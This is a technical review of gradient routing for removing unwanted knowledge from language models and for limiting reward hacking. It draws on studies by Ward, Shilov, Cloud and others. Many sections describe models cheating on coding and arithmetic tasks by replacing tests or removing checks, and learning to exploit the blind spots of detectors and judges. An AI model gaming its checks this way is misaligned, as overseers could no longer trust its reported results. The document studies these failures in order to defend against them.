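A false alarm can remove something useful from the network. If a detector for hazardous biology flags a harmless article about vaccines, then under a strict mask, ablation deletes whatever the network learned from it. Filtering loses much the same information, since it discards the article before training. Gradient routing may also lose part of what the network learns from unflagged vaccine articles, because forget parameters that already represent facts about vaccines can absorb it. Ward and colleagues suspect that some useful skills end up in the forget parameters even without false alarms, because unflagged examples train both sets of parameters.

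### The cost of high recall

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, accepted many false alarms to miss as little hazardous biology as possible. A language model compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology, and their filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in a large web collection. This filter is the detector with 98% recall and 44% precision that Shilov and colleagues cite.

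If those rates held for the whole collection, the filter would discard about 84,000 of every million documents, 37,000 of them hazardous and 47,000 harmless. About 760 hazardous documents would get through. But these figures imply that almost 4% of the collection is about hazardous biology, which seems high for general web text. If the true share were 0.5%, at most 6% of the discarded documents could be hazardous.

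A developer with plenty of data can often tolerate this. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and made up for the discarded documents by training on the rest slightly more than once. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities. For the final stage of training, they also tried a second classifier that reviewed the documents the term list had caught. This reduced the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

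With gradient routing, the developer can also put the documents that the second classifier clears into the unlabeled pool, where they train both sets of parameters. The retain parameters then still learn from the harmless documents, and the forget parameters may absorb any hazardous ones that the classifier cleared by mistake. Filtering lacks this protection when it keeps the same documents.

### Varying misses and false alarms together

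Shilov and colleagues varied recall and the false-alarm rate together in their bilingual experiment on removing Spanish. A July 2026 claim on an online forum that nobody had varied false alarms in gradient routing was therefore mistaken.

They always put a tenth of the English stories in the trusted pool. For each combination, they put a chosen share of the Spanish stories (the recall) and of the English stories (the false-alarm rate) in the flagged pool, and the rest in the unlabeled pool. The table shows the pool sizes in millions of tokens for 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate, assuming the false-alarm rate applies to the English outside the trusted pool.

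| Pool | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 574 | 84 |
| Unlabeled | 144 | 336 |
| Trusted | 0 | 47 |

The gradient-routed network trained on all three pools, while the filtered network trained only on the last two. Each network went through its data once, so false alarms also shortened the filtered network's training.

At any recall below 100%, gradient routing removed Spanish clearly better than filtering did, especially at recall between 40% and 80%. Its English was worse than filtering's in most combinations, but this gap shrank as the detector got less accurate.

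The shrinking gap doesn't show that gradient routing tolerates false alarms well, because Shilov and colleagues report the difference between the two networks' losses, and false alarms harm both. If a filter discards half of the English stories, the network trained on the remaining data becomes worse at English, which narrows the gap even if the routed network gets worse too.

The trusted pool also made the test easier. Even if the detector had flagged all the other English, the retain parameters would still have trained on 47 million tokens of correctly labeled English stories. These stories were a random sample, so they covered every common kind of English story. The false alarms were also random, whereas a real biology detector would concentrate them on subjects such as vaccines and might leave few unflagged examples of those subjects.

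Finally, Spanish was so common that precision stayed high. At 98% recall, precision could not fall below about 63%, even if the detector flagged every English story outside the trusted pool. The experiment therefore could not test precision as low as the biology filter's 44%. That filter would flag only about 5% of harmless documents, but these would still outnumber the hazardous ones it caught because harmless documents are far more common. With the same recall and false-alarm rate in the bilingual experiment, 97% of the flagged tokens would be Spanish. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about forget parameters that train mostly on wanted text.

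Even so, the results suggest that a developer should set the detector's threshold to flag fewer documents for gradient routing than for filtering, accepting lower recall for higher precision, if the figures carry over to other settings. A filtered network trains fully on any example the detector misses, whereas leakage with gradient routing in the bilingual experiment was at most 2% for the largest network at recalls of 60% or more. A false alarm does about as much harm with either method, or somewhat more with gradient routing. Flagging fewer documents would be a mistake if the extra misses were concentrated in one kind of example that the forget parameters could not absorb.

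### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues also tested their method, Selective Gradient Masking, with the errors of a real classifier. They trained a network with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia (3.7 billion tokens) and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's own classifier scores articles on 64 topics, and they labeled each article with only its highest-scoring topic. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens.

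They did not hide any labels, because the classifier already missed some biology. For example, an article on an infectious disease might contain a lot of biology but count as medicine. Labeling a whole article is also too coarse when only a few sentences are about biology. Rathi (2026) addresses this in filtering by removing individual tokens instead of documents, and finds that the approach becomes more effective with scale.

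In each layer, the forget parameters were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All networks trained for the same number of steps, so those trained on filtered data spent more of their training on the remaining articles.

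To compare the results, Shilov and colleagues trained four unfiltered networks of different sizes and fitted a curve $\ell=\alpha C^{-\beta}$ for each subject area, where $\ell$ is the loss and $C$ the amount of computation used in training. If the largest unfiltered network has loss $\ell_0$ and another network has loss $\ell$, the second network's compute penalty is

$$1-\frac{C(\ell)}{C(\ell_0)}=1-\left(\frac{\ell_0}{\ell}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

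A 38% penalty means ordinary training could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low penalty on everything else.

| Method | Biology | Related fields | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% or 6% |

Selective Gradient Masking removed the most biology knowledge. Its biology loss was also higher than either filter's when the networks had equal loss on general knowledge or on the related fields, so the result is not just due to a worse network. The increase was spread over many biology tokens instead of a few extreme ones. Repeating the experiment with military topics in place of biology gave similar results.

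The difference between 95% and 99% is less certain than it looks because the 99% figure is an extrapolation. The two figures mean that the filtered network's biology was equivalent to 5% of ordinary training and the masked network's to 1%, but the smallest network used to fit the curve trained with about 1.8% of the largest network's computation.

The same classifier also chose the biology articles for the test, so the test measures knowledge of the kind of biology that the classifier recognizes. If the classifier missed some kind of biology, the network could have learned all of it without affecting the biology score.

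Shilov and colleagues give the general-knowledge penalty as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The filters have negative penalties because their networks trained on more general articles in place of the removed ones. The masked network's general knowledge was equivalent to about 14% less computation than that of the weak filter's network.

The effect on wanted knowledge near the boundary is clearest in the related fields. The masked network and the weak filter used the same flags, and neither treated articles on medicine, chemistry or the environment as biology. But the penalty in these fields was 38% with masking and 7% with the weak filter. Absorption would explain the difference, since the forget parameters had learned features of biology that are also useful for medicine, and ablation deleted them. Shilov and colleagues see the result as an advantage over the strict filter, because the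 masked network kept more of the related fields and less biology. Compared with the weak filter, however, masking probably also removed some medical knowledge that a developer would want to keep. The average loss on these articles cannot separate that knowledge from biology that the classifier missed.

Removing a subject can harm other knowledge even without false alarms, because subjects often share useful features. In an experiment by Roland and colleagues, filtering with perfect labels gave a compute ratio of 0.92 on general text. The ratio was 0.99 when half the labels were missing, because the network then trained on more of the sensitive data.

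### How strict the mask should be

A looser mask would reduce the damage from false alarms, because flagged text could still train part of the network that remains. Roland and colleagues measured the tradeoff between general performance and removal on children's stories with accurate labels. When flagged stories never updated the shared core, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on the removed topics. When flagged stories always updated it, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89. Roland and colleagues did not test false alarms, but at the intermediate setting of 0.5, half of the batches flagged by mistake would still train the core.

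Shilov and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on Wikipedia. They tried two versions that let biology articles update some of the weights that remain after ablation, such as the output weights of the attention heads and neurons. Both ended with better general and related knowledge than the strict mask. However, at equal loss on that knowledge, they retained more biology than the strictly masked network or either filtered one. The original version by Cloud and colleagues, which masks activation gradients instead of parameter gradients, was much less efficient. It finished training with about the same losses that the weak filter's network had reached after only 20% of training.

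The strict mask also limited what the network learned about biology. Even before ablation, the network had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, because so few parameters could learn from the flagged articles. Ablation raised the penalty to 99%. In a looser version with 256 forget neurons per layer, the penalty was 30% before ablation and 88% afterward. This version would suit a developer who also wants to offer the complete model to trusted users.

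### Relearning biology

A high loss can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the network no longer uses it. Shilov and colleagues therefore trained each network further on equal amounts of biology and other text, and counted the steps until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered network. For comparison, they also tested the unfiltered network after applying RMU, which scrambles internal representations.

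| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

Gradient routing removed biology more thoroughly than RMU did. Recovering the knowledge took 92 million tokens, about two thirds of all the biology in the Wikipedia collection and almost as much data as learning it the first time.

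The comparison with filtering is closer. The masked network was slightly worse at general knowledge, which might by itself have slowed its relearning. To test this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the procedure with filtered networks from earlier in training. They chose the weakly filtered network after 8,500 of about 9,700 steps and the strictly filtered one after 8,000, because at those points both had a slightly higher loss on general knowledge than the finished masked network.

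In this comparison, the masked network needed about as many relearning steps as the weak filter's. Its biology loss started higher but fell faster at first, then followed nearly the same curve. Shilov and colleagues conclude that part of the removal may have been superficial. This matters for absorption because the two networks had the same flags and differed in how they handled flagged and missed biology. The masked network's initial advantage over the weak filter could show that it learned less from the missed biology, but this advantage disappeared during relearning. The test therefore supports the claim that gradient routing removes flagged biology about as durably as filtering, but not that it removes missed biology more durably.

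O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models for longer, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biology text. These models resisted the attack much better than models given protective training only after pretraining. Shilov and colleagues tested a much smaller network, so the step counts are not comparable.

### Why anchor updates need clean and varied data

Roland and colleagues provide the most direct test of anchor updates in pretraining. In their design, an anchor update is a batch of general text that trains the core without any module. They varied the probability of including a module and measured the core's performance on general stories after removing all modules.

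| Probability of including a module | Compute ratio on general stories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | about 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.79 |

At a probability of 1, the core never trained on general stories alone and came to depend on the modules. Even a minority of anchor updates prevented most of this damage. The ratio on removed topics changed less, from 0.77 with only anchor updates to 0.71 with none. The core's poorer overall performance may explain some of that decline.

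Labels were accurate in this test, so the anchor updates contained no sensitive text. On Wikipedia, by contrast, Shilov and colleagues used a random tenth of the articles without a biology label for these updates. Any biology the classifier had missed in those articles trained the retain parameters while the forget parameters were off, so the forget parameters could not absorb it.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $q$ be the share of the missed material that falls into the trusted pool, and let $\lambda$ be the leakage from the rest. The pool's share trains the retain parameters in the ordinary way, so total leakage is about

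$$q+(1-q)\lambda .$$

With $\lambda=1\%$, total leakage is 1% if the trusted pool is perfectly clean. If the pool is a random tenth of the unflagged data, it contains about a tenth of the missed material, and total leakage rises to 10.9%, almost all of it from the anchor updates. Using a random 1% of the unflagged data would reduce the total to about 2%.

This may help explain why Ward and colleagues could use very impure anchor data when they fine-tuned a model on a fixed set of recorded coding attempts. Their trusted pool was a random 1% of the unflagged attempts. About 44% of those attempts involved cheating, but the pool contained only about 1% of the missed cheats. After ablation, the model did not cheat on any of 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to.

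Choosing only articles that the classifier rates as very unlikely to be biology would make the trusted pool cleaner, but the pool would then contain many articles on sports and music and few on vaccines or ecology. The retain parameters would rarely be trained without the forget parameters on the wanted subjects closest to biology, where false alarms are also most likely. To protect those subjects, the trusted pool needs harmless examples of them that someone has checked by means other than the classifier. The bilingual experiment's trusted pool included such examples automatically because it was a random sample of stories known to be in English.

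## Reinforcement learning with detectors that have blind spots

A detector's blind spot can grow during reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, because a model that loses reward for the cheats the detector catches can switch to the ones it misses.

### A gridworld with partial oversight

Cloud and colleagues ran the first gradient routing experiment of this kind in a simulated five-by-five grid. An agent starts on a random square and can walk to a wanted goal, the diamond, or an unwanted one, the ghost. An episode ends when the agent reaches either goal or after 32 moves. Each goal has a fixed probability of being under oversight. When the agent reaches a goal, the trainer learns which one it was only if that goal is under oversight, and otherwise learns only that the agent reached one of the two. The agent can see in advance which goals are under oversight, so the network can learn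 the feature that determines which labels are missing.

Cloud and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels:

- **Penalty.** The agent loses a point for reaching a ghost under oversight and gains a point for reaching any other goal, including a ghost that nobody observes.
- **Filtering.** The agent trains only on episodes whose outcome the trainer knows.
- **Routing.** The agent gains a point for reaching either goal. The network contains a diamond expert and a ghost expert, and a third component, the gate, blends their outputs. When the trainer knows which goal the agent reached, only the matching expert learns from the episode, and the gate learns to rely on that expert. All other episodes update the whole network. After training, Cloud and colleagues fixed the gate so that only the diamond expert controlled the agent.

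The penalized agent learned to walk to the ghost whenever the ghost was closer than the diamond and not under oversight, which is nearly the best strategy for the reward it received. The routed agent outperformed both alternatives when oversight was scarce. It had some success with oversight of only 1% of goals, and with 5% it did about as well as the alternatives did with six times as much.

Filtering failed for a different reason. Below 40% oversight, the filtered agent never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond, however long it trained. Cloud and colleagues trained another agent on an equally small but random sample of episodes with all outcomes known, and it eventually learned the task. The filtered agent therefore failed because of which episodes it saw, not because it saw too few. With 10% oversight, even the random-sample agent needed three to four times as many training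 steps as the routed agent to reach the same performance early on. The random-sample agent ended up slightly better, because the routed agent still crossed the ghost's square when it lay on the shortest path.

The gridworld is an easy test of whether routing can cover a blind spot. Walking to an unobserved ghost takes the same skill as walking to an observed one, so the ghost expert could learn what it needed for unlabeled episodes from labeled ones. In coding, removing a check is different from replacing a test, so an expert that learns one may not learn the other. The gate also helped the experts stay specialized, since without it their early specialization faded on average.

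A 2026 replication posted on an online forum cast doubt on whether the gridworld needs routing. The penalized agent at first got better at reaching the diamond and got worse only later, as it learned to exploit the gaps in oversight. One can therefore reserve some of the labeled episodes to measure performance during training, and keep the best version of the agent. With 1% oversight, half of it reserved, the penalized agent did only slightly worse than the routed one over eight runs. At other levels of oversight the two were mostly on par, although the routing results in those comparisons were estimated by eye from the published graph.

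Early stopping is a fair objection to the gridworld result, but it depends on the labeled episodes being representative of the unlabeled ones. In the gridworld, chance decides which goals are under oversight, so there are labeled episodes of every kind. A developer whose detector never recognizes removed checks has no such sample. If they used that detector to choose a stopping point, they would see detected cheating fall as the model switched from replacing tests to removing checks. Ward and colleagues show this in their experiment. They scored their trained models using only the reward and the rate of detected cheating, both of which a developer could observe. Among the models trained without routing, the best-scoring one cheated on 28% of its attempts.

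### How a penalty selects for the cheats it misses

A small calculation shows how much the pattern of misses matters. Suppose that 2.0% of a model's attempts replace the test, 1.6% remove the check, and the rest are honest. A cheat earns a reward of 1, and an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average because it succeeds 60% of the time. In each round of training, let the share of each kind of attempt grow in proportion to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its average reward. After $t$ rounds,

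$$p_i(t)=\frac{p_i(0)\,e^{r_i t}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{r_j t}} .$$

The next table shows the shares after ten rounds. Both detectors start with 56% recall, and the penalty cancels the reward for every cheat they flag.

| Detector | Honest | Replaced tests | Removed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| Flags a random 56% of cheats | 99% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Flags all replaced tests and no removed checks | 52% | 0% | 48% |

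If the misses are random, each kind of cheating earns 0.44 on average. Honest work earns more, so cheating dies out even though the detector misses almost half of it. With the blind spot, removing a check always earns 1. Removing checks becomes more common than it would have been without any detector, because the penalty has eliminated its main competitor. Even with random misses, cheating would earn more than honest work if the detector caught fewer than 40% of cheats.

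As with noisy labels, random errors in the reward weaken the learning signal without reversing it, as long as the two error rates sum to less than 1. But if the chance of a false reward depends on what the model writes, the model can raise that chance itself. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards for language models and found that the damage depends less on how often errors occur than on whether the model can find and reproduce them. Random errors mostly slowed learning, although they also lowered final accuracy in some setups with limited training. This evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

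Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled of these experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on decimal arithmetic and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Randomly reversing rewards delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. Results were much worse when the checker accepted every answer containing a certain word. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy reached 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with one such word and 0.6% with another. The first word fitted easily into correct solutions, and learning stopped once nearly every attempt earned full reward. The second belonged to a style of answering that produced wrong results, so training on it destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

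Which outcome occurred depended on how common the trigger was at first and how much more reward an answer earned by including it. The checker's initial error rate did not predict either outcome, and it can be very low before a collapse. When a word triggered the error only half the time, the model did not exploit it. A detector may therefore be able to discourage a kind of cheating without catching every instance, but it does need to catch some.

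In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) show that realistic detectors make learnable errors. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on programming problems whose tests had a loophole. Some detectors were language models acting as judges, and others were probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. For comparison, they simulated detectors by reversing a random share of the true labels. They repeated each experiment ten times.

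Most runs with a penalty from a real detector still ended in cheating. Simulated detectors with 70% and 90% accuracy prevented cheating at least as well, even when the real detectors were more accurate at the start. With the 90% simulated detector, honest attempts earned a higher average reward than cheating (about 1.25 versus 0.8). The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the real detectors, so those detectors' initial accuracy was a poor guide to how well they would prevent cheating.

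Wong and colleagues also found that the models cheated less when the training problems were easier. This fits the calculation above, because a model that often succeeds honestly has less to gain from cheating.

### Two adapters instead of a penalty

The method of Ward and colleagues keeps the detector out of the reward. They call it GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. It starts from a pretrained language model and freezes all its parameters. In every layer, it adds two small groups of neurons, called adapters, next to the existing ones. If $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ is the output of the layer's original neurons for an input $x$, the new output is

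$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)+g_R(x)+g_F(x),$$

where $g_R$ is the retain adapter and $g_F$ the forget adapter. The outgoing weights of both adapters start at zero, so at first they have no effect. For the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and together they add about 0.7% to the number of parameters.

Ward and colleagues first tried a more common kind of adapter, LoRA, which adds a correction to an existing weight matrix. It localized cheating less well, and they suggest a reason. If two corrections $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_F$ are added to the same matrix $W$, the network depends only on the sum $W+\Delta_R+\Delta_F$. The loss then has the same gradient with respect to both:

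$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_R}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Delta_F}.$$

Every unflagged example would change both corrections identically, regardless of what the forget adapter had already learned. LoRA's corrections are less flexible than full matrices, so the problem is milder in practice. Separate neurons avoid this problem because each adapter computes its own intermediate values.

Each step of training goes as follows.

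1. With both adapters on, the model makes several attempts at each task in the environment where it can cheat.
2. With only the retain adapter on, it makes attempts in an anchor environment.
3. The detector flags some of the attempts from the first environment.
4. The method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same prompt, leaving flagged attempts out of that average.
5. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, and anchor attempts update only the retain adapter.

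If $L_U$, $L_F$ and $L_A$ are the total losses on the unflagged, flagged and anchor attempts, and $N$ is the number of attempts, the gradients are

$$G_R=\frac1N\nabla_{\theta_R}\left(L_U+0\cdot L_F+L_A\right),\qquad G_F=\frac1N\nabla_{\theta_F}\left(L_U+2L_F\right).$$

The factor of 2 compensates for the mask, because an unflagged attempt trains two adapters of the same size and a flagged attempt trains only one. Without this factor, the model would learn detected cheats more slowly than undetected ones, so the detector would act as a weak penalty.

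The factor also required a change to the optimizer. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so it would largely cancel a change in the overall size of an adapter's gradient. Ward and colleagues therefore use a version that estimates the size from the gradient the adapter would have had without routing.

The changed average in step 4 protects the retain adapter. Flagged cheats usually have high rewards. If they counted toward the average, most unflagged attempts would fall below it, and the retain adapter would mainly learn what not to do. Take again the four attempts at one puzzle, of which all but the honest failure earned a reward of 1. The table shows how far each attempt stands above the average under three rules. (The actual method also divides by the spread of the group's rewards.)

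| Attempt | No intervention | Penalty of 1 | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| Honest solution | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Replaced test, flagged | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.33, forget adapter only |
| Removed check, missed | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Under the penalty, removing a check earns one point more reward than replacing a test. GRAFT rewards the two equally, so it doesn't favor cheats that the detector misses.

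The retain adapter still learns from the removed check, with the same weight as from the honest solution. If the developer discarded the flagged attempt, the retain adapter would get exactly the same values. GRAFT therefore differs from filtering in its forget adapter, which learns the flagged cheats and is active when the model makes its next attempts.

### Results on the arithmetic puzzle

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on the arithmetic puzzle with Qwen3-8B. They first fine-tuned the model on recorded solutions that included some cheating, so that it would reliably discover how to cheat. After fine-tuning, it cheated on 4.7% of attempts. It replaced the test in 2.0% of all attempts, removed the check in 1.6% and substituted an easier problem in 0.8%. The detector flagged only replaced tests, so its initial recall was about 43%. Cheating was impossible on the anchor problems.

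| Training | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty | about 26% |
| Both adapters, no routing, forget adapter deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT | 1.6% |
| GRAFT without anchor updates | 0.4% |

Without intervention, the model came to replace the test in most attempts, and two of three runs collapsed. The penalty eliminated replaced tests, but the model then removed the check in about a quarter of its attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. The version without routing shows that adding neurons and later deleting half of them does not by itself remove cheating. GRAFT's result is an average over eight runs, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

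GRAFT also improved performance on the puzzle, which Ward and colleagues measured in a version that made cheating impossible. In the text they report a gain of roughly 16 percentage points over the starting model, but in their detailed results the success rate rose 19 points, from 60.2% to 79.2%. Without anchor updates it reached 77.8%, a gain of 17.6 points, so mixing up the results with and without anchor updates would not explain the discrepancy. Either figure is large compared with the standard error of 1 point. A model trained only on the anchor problems improved only slightly, so most of the gain came from practice on the puzzle.

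These results are strong evidence against penalties with a blind spot, but weaker evidence that the forget adapter can absorb missed cheats. Before ablation, the GRAFT model replaced the test in up to 38% of its attempts, while the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training. One of three mechanisms that Ward and colleagues propose is that the model already had a cheat that worked, so training did not push it towards another. The retain adapter was therefore exposed to few removed checks, and the experiment does not show what would have happened if there had been many.

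A test in other environments gives some evidence that the forget adapter had learned more than one trick. Ward and colleagues gave the trained model programming problems with a similar format and similar loopholes. With both adapters on, it cheated on 39.6% of the problems in one collection, compared with 11.5% for the starting model. It mostly used a kind of cheat that was impossible in the arithmetic puzzle it was trained on. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%. The model trained with a penalty, which had no separate part to delete, cheated on about 39% of the same problems.

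Ward and colleagues also tried five prompts that differed more from the original format, and this generalization failed on four of them. With those four, the model cheated about as rarely as the starting model even with both adapters on, and deleting the forget adapter lowered its success rate by 3 to 7 points. The adapter therefore contained useful skills and no visible cheating in those settings.

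### Six small environments

Ward and colleagues tested whether the result held more widely by training SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 135 million parameters, in six simple environments. In each one, half of the prompts offered extra reward for an unwanted behavior, and the detector recognized only some forms of that behavior. In one environment, the model answered questions about household objects and earned a bonus for adding certain emphatic words, one of which the detector missed. The initial recall in the table follows from the published rates of each form before training.

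| Environment | Intended task | Rewarded cheat | Initial recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat_extra | Copy a phrase once | Copy it several times | about 33% |
| addition | Add two numbers | Add emphatic words | 81% |
| sort | Sort a list | Copy the list unsorted | 30% |
| object_qa | Answer questions about objects | Add emphatic words | 20% |
| cities_qa | Answer questions about cities | Add emphatic words | 59% |
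| persona_qa | Answer questions politely or plainly | Add flattering words | 33% |

Here, penalties and filtering both almost eliminated the detected forms of cheating, but the models then used the undetected forms at high rates. GRAFT left less cheating than any other method and still improved on the starting model's performance at the intended tasks. Before ablation, its models used detected and undetected forms without regard to the detector. In some environments, undetected cheats kept appearing throughout training, unlike in the arithmetic puzzle. The low rate of cheating after ablation in those environments is therefore better evidence than the puzzle result that routing can limit what the retain adapter learns from missed cheats.

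However, the method in these tests combined routing with penalties. Ward and colleagues could not find good anchor environments for such a small model, so for anchor updates they used the same tasks with only the retain adapter on and penalized any cheating that the detector flagged. They did this for a fifth of all attempts. The penalty may have helped to suppress the detected forms of cheating, but it did not suppress the undetected forms in the comparison runs.

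Without these anchor updates, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments and below the starting model's level in a third. Ward and colleagues also tried anchor updates on the prompts that did not reward cheating. The model did not cheat after ablation, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt. With a penalty in place of routing, the model still cheated in five of the six environments when half of its attempts were on such prompts. But these prompts also gave the model direct practice at the task, so the gains in performance may not be due to routing.

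In another set of runs, Ward and colleagues varied the probability that the detector would flag a cheat it could recognize, using 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. GRAFT produced less cheating than the penalty at every probability, and often reduced it considerably even at 0.1. At that probability, the detector in object_qa started by flagging about 2% of all cheating, because it could recognize only 20% of cheats at first. But GRAFT was often worse than the penalty at the intended task. The penalty was also the same size in all these runs, so a larger one might have made up for some of the random misses.

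Swapping the detected and undetected forms gave a less favorable result. GRAFT still nearly eliminated cheating in cities_qa and persona_qa, but elsewhere the model cheated about 60% of the time. Ward and colleagues say GRAFT succeeded in the first two because a substantial share of the cheating remained detectable.

Low initial recall cannot fully explain the failure. After the exchange, the detector in the addition environment would have recognized at least 19% of cheats at the start, close to the 20% in object_qa, where GRAFT worked. The two environments also reward the same words. The results may differ because of which form of the cheat the model comes to use most during training. If it settles early on cheats the detector misses, the detector flags too few examples for the forget adapter to specialize, and the retain adapter learns the cheat like any other rewarded behavior.

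Ward and colleagues chose the six environments so that ordinary training would lead to detectable cheating and penalties would lead to undetectable cheating. Their choice of blind spots favors GRAFT, though they did not intend it to, because a forget adapter learns most when detected cheats are common. Swapping the detectable and undetectable forms of cheating removes this advantage in at least one environment. They did not measure how often penalties lead to undetected cheating in practice.

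### Fine-tuning on recorded cheating

The fine-tuning experiment on recorded coding attempts, mentioned earlier for its impure anchor data, used Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. Half of the attempts involved cheating, and the detector flagged a random 20% of those. This tests low recall at a larger scale but does not test a blind spot.

The models differed most clearly when the prompt told them to look for ways around the intended solution. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated on the 99 test tasks, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30%. A version with both adapters but no routing cheated on roughly 80%. The GRAFT model solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered data.

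Removing what the model learned from the recorded cheats cannot fully explain this result. Turning both adapters off leaves the untrained model, which cheats on about 30% of the tasks. The retain adapter must therefore have made the model less likely to cheat than it was before training. Perfect filtering did not have this effect. Ward and colleagues note that a model that ignores an explicit instruction may not be desirable, and they present the result only as evidence that the method can reduce a tendency.

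These results are quite uncertain. Each method was trained only once, so the comparison does not show how much the results vary between runs. Even for this one model, zero cheats in 99 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The cheating and honest attempts in the recorded data may also have been easier to separate because a special prompt elicited only the cheating ones. Ward and colleagues removed that prompt from the data, but the two kinds of attempts could still differ in style.

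Without the instruction to cheat, the advantage mostly disappeared. Every method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, except for training on all the data and for discarding only the flagged attempts. The version without routing also stayed below 5% and solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

### When routing fails or adds little

Routing leaves the reward for cheating in place, which can prevent the model from learning the intended task. In the usual sort environment, a formatting instruction marks the prompts where copying the list earns no reward. Ward and colleagues removed this cue in another version, so only a subtle difference in the position of the largest number distinguished those prompts. The model then copied the list on every prompt. It never produced a sorted list that training could reinforce, so the retain adapter learned nothing about sorting. A penalty did slightly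 better because it made sorting worthwhile on more of the prompts.

The changed average can make this problem worse. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at a puzzle are flagged cheats and one is an honest solution. The honest solution is then the only attempt in its average, so its reward equals the average and it has no effect on either adapter. The retain adapter can learn from a prompt only if at least two unflagged attempts at it have different rewards.

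Even when the model practices the task, removing the forget adapter can also remove some of what it learned. Ward and colleagues suspect this is one reason GRAFT often did worse than a penalty on the intended task. They see a tradeoff between more effective learning and the risk of undetected cheating, and suggest combining the two methods. A developer with several detectors could use some to set penalties and others to route updates.

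Inoculation prompting, a simpler method, can also work as well as GRAFT. It adds an instruction during training that permits or requests cheating and removes it afterward, so that the model associates cheating with the instruction. When every prompt in the arithmetic experiment allowed cheating, the model cheated more and learned the puzzle less well than with GRAFT. In a variant where only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both measures. The other half gave the model honest practice, and every method Ward and colleagues tried reached about the same success rate on the puzzle. Inoculation prompting also needed no detector during training, although they used one beforehand to identify promising instructions.

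The reinforcement learning experiments used only simple rules as detectors, with blind spots the researchers had chosen. Ward and colleagues did not test a language model as the detector, although developers are likely to use one in practice. Wong and colleagues found that penalties from such judges often fail. Routing would remove the direct reward for deceiving the judge, but a judge's blind spots could be harder to cover than a missing word in a list, since they might include forms of cheating that have little in common with those it detects. The judge would also raise false alarms.

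## Why missed examples may follow flagged ones

In several experiments, deleting the forget parameters removed much of what the network had learned from missed examples as well as from flagged ones. This result has no settled explanation. How much the retain parameters learn from missed cheats depends on how many occur in training, how strongly each one updates the network, and how much of that update reaches the retain parameters. Ward and colleagues propose that preempted exploration could reduce the first quantity, inoculation the second, and absorption the third.

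### Three candidate mechanisms

Preempted exploration can occur only in reinforcement learning, because the number of missed examples in a fixed dataset cannot change. A model that already earns full reward by replacing tests gains little from removing checks, so it may rarely try to remove them.

Inoculation makes each update smaller. Training computes the loss with both sets of parameters active. If what the forget parameters learn from replaced tests also makes removed checks more likely, the full network already predicts removed checks well, and little error remains for either set to learn from.

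With absorption, a cheat that the detector misses strengthens features the forget parameters already have instead of creating new ones in the retain parameters. If this also increases the forget parameters' share of the next update, localization reinforces itself.

The term "absorption" originally covered more than this. Cloud and colleagues described it in three steps:

1. Routing a limited set of examples to one region creates features there that are useful for a broader task.
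2. Those features contribute to the network's predictions on related examples that nobody routed, which lowers the error on them.
3. Because the error is lower, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

They added that absorption may amplify the features that cause it. Their account relies on the lower error, which Ward and colleagues call inoculation. Shilov and colleagues, like Roland and colleagues, instead use "absorption" for the concentration of updates in the forget parameters, and the word has that narrower meaning here. The difference matters because frozen forget parameters can inoculate a network but cannot absorb updates.

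| Mechanism | What it predicts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Preempted exploration | Missed cheats stay rare in the model's attempts | Missed cheats are common in training, yet ablation removes them |
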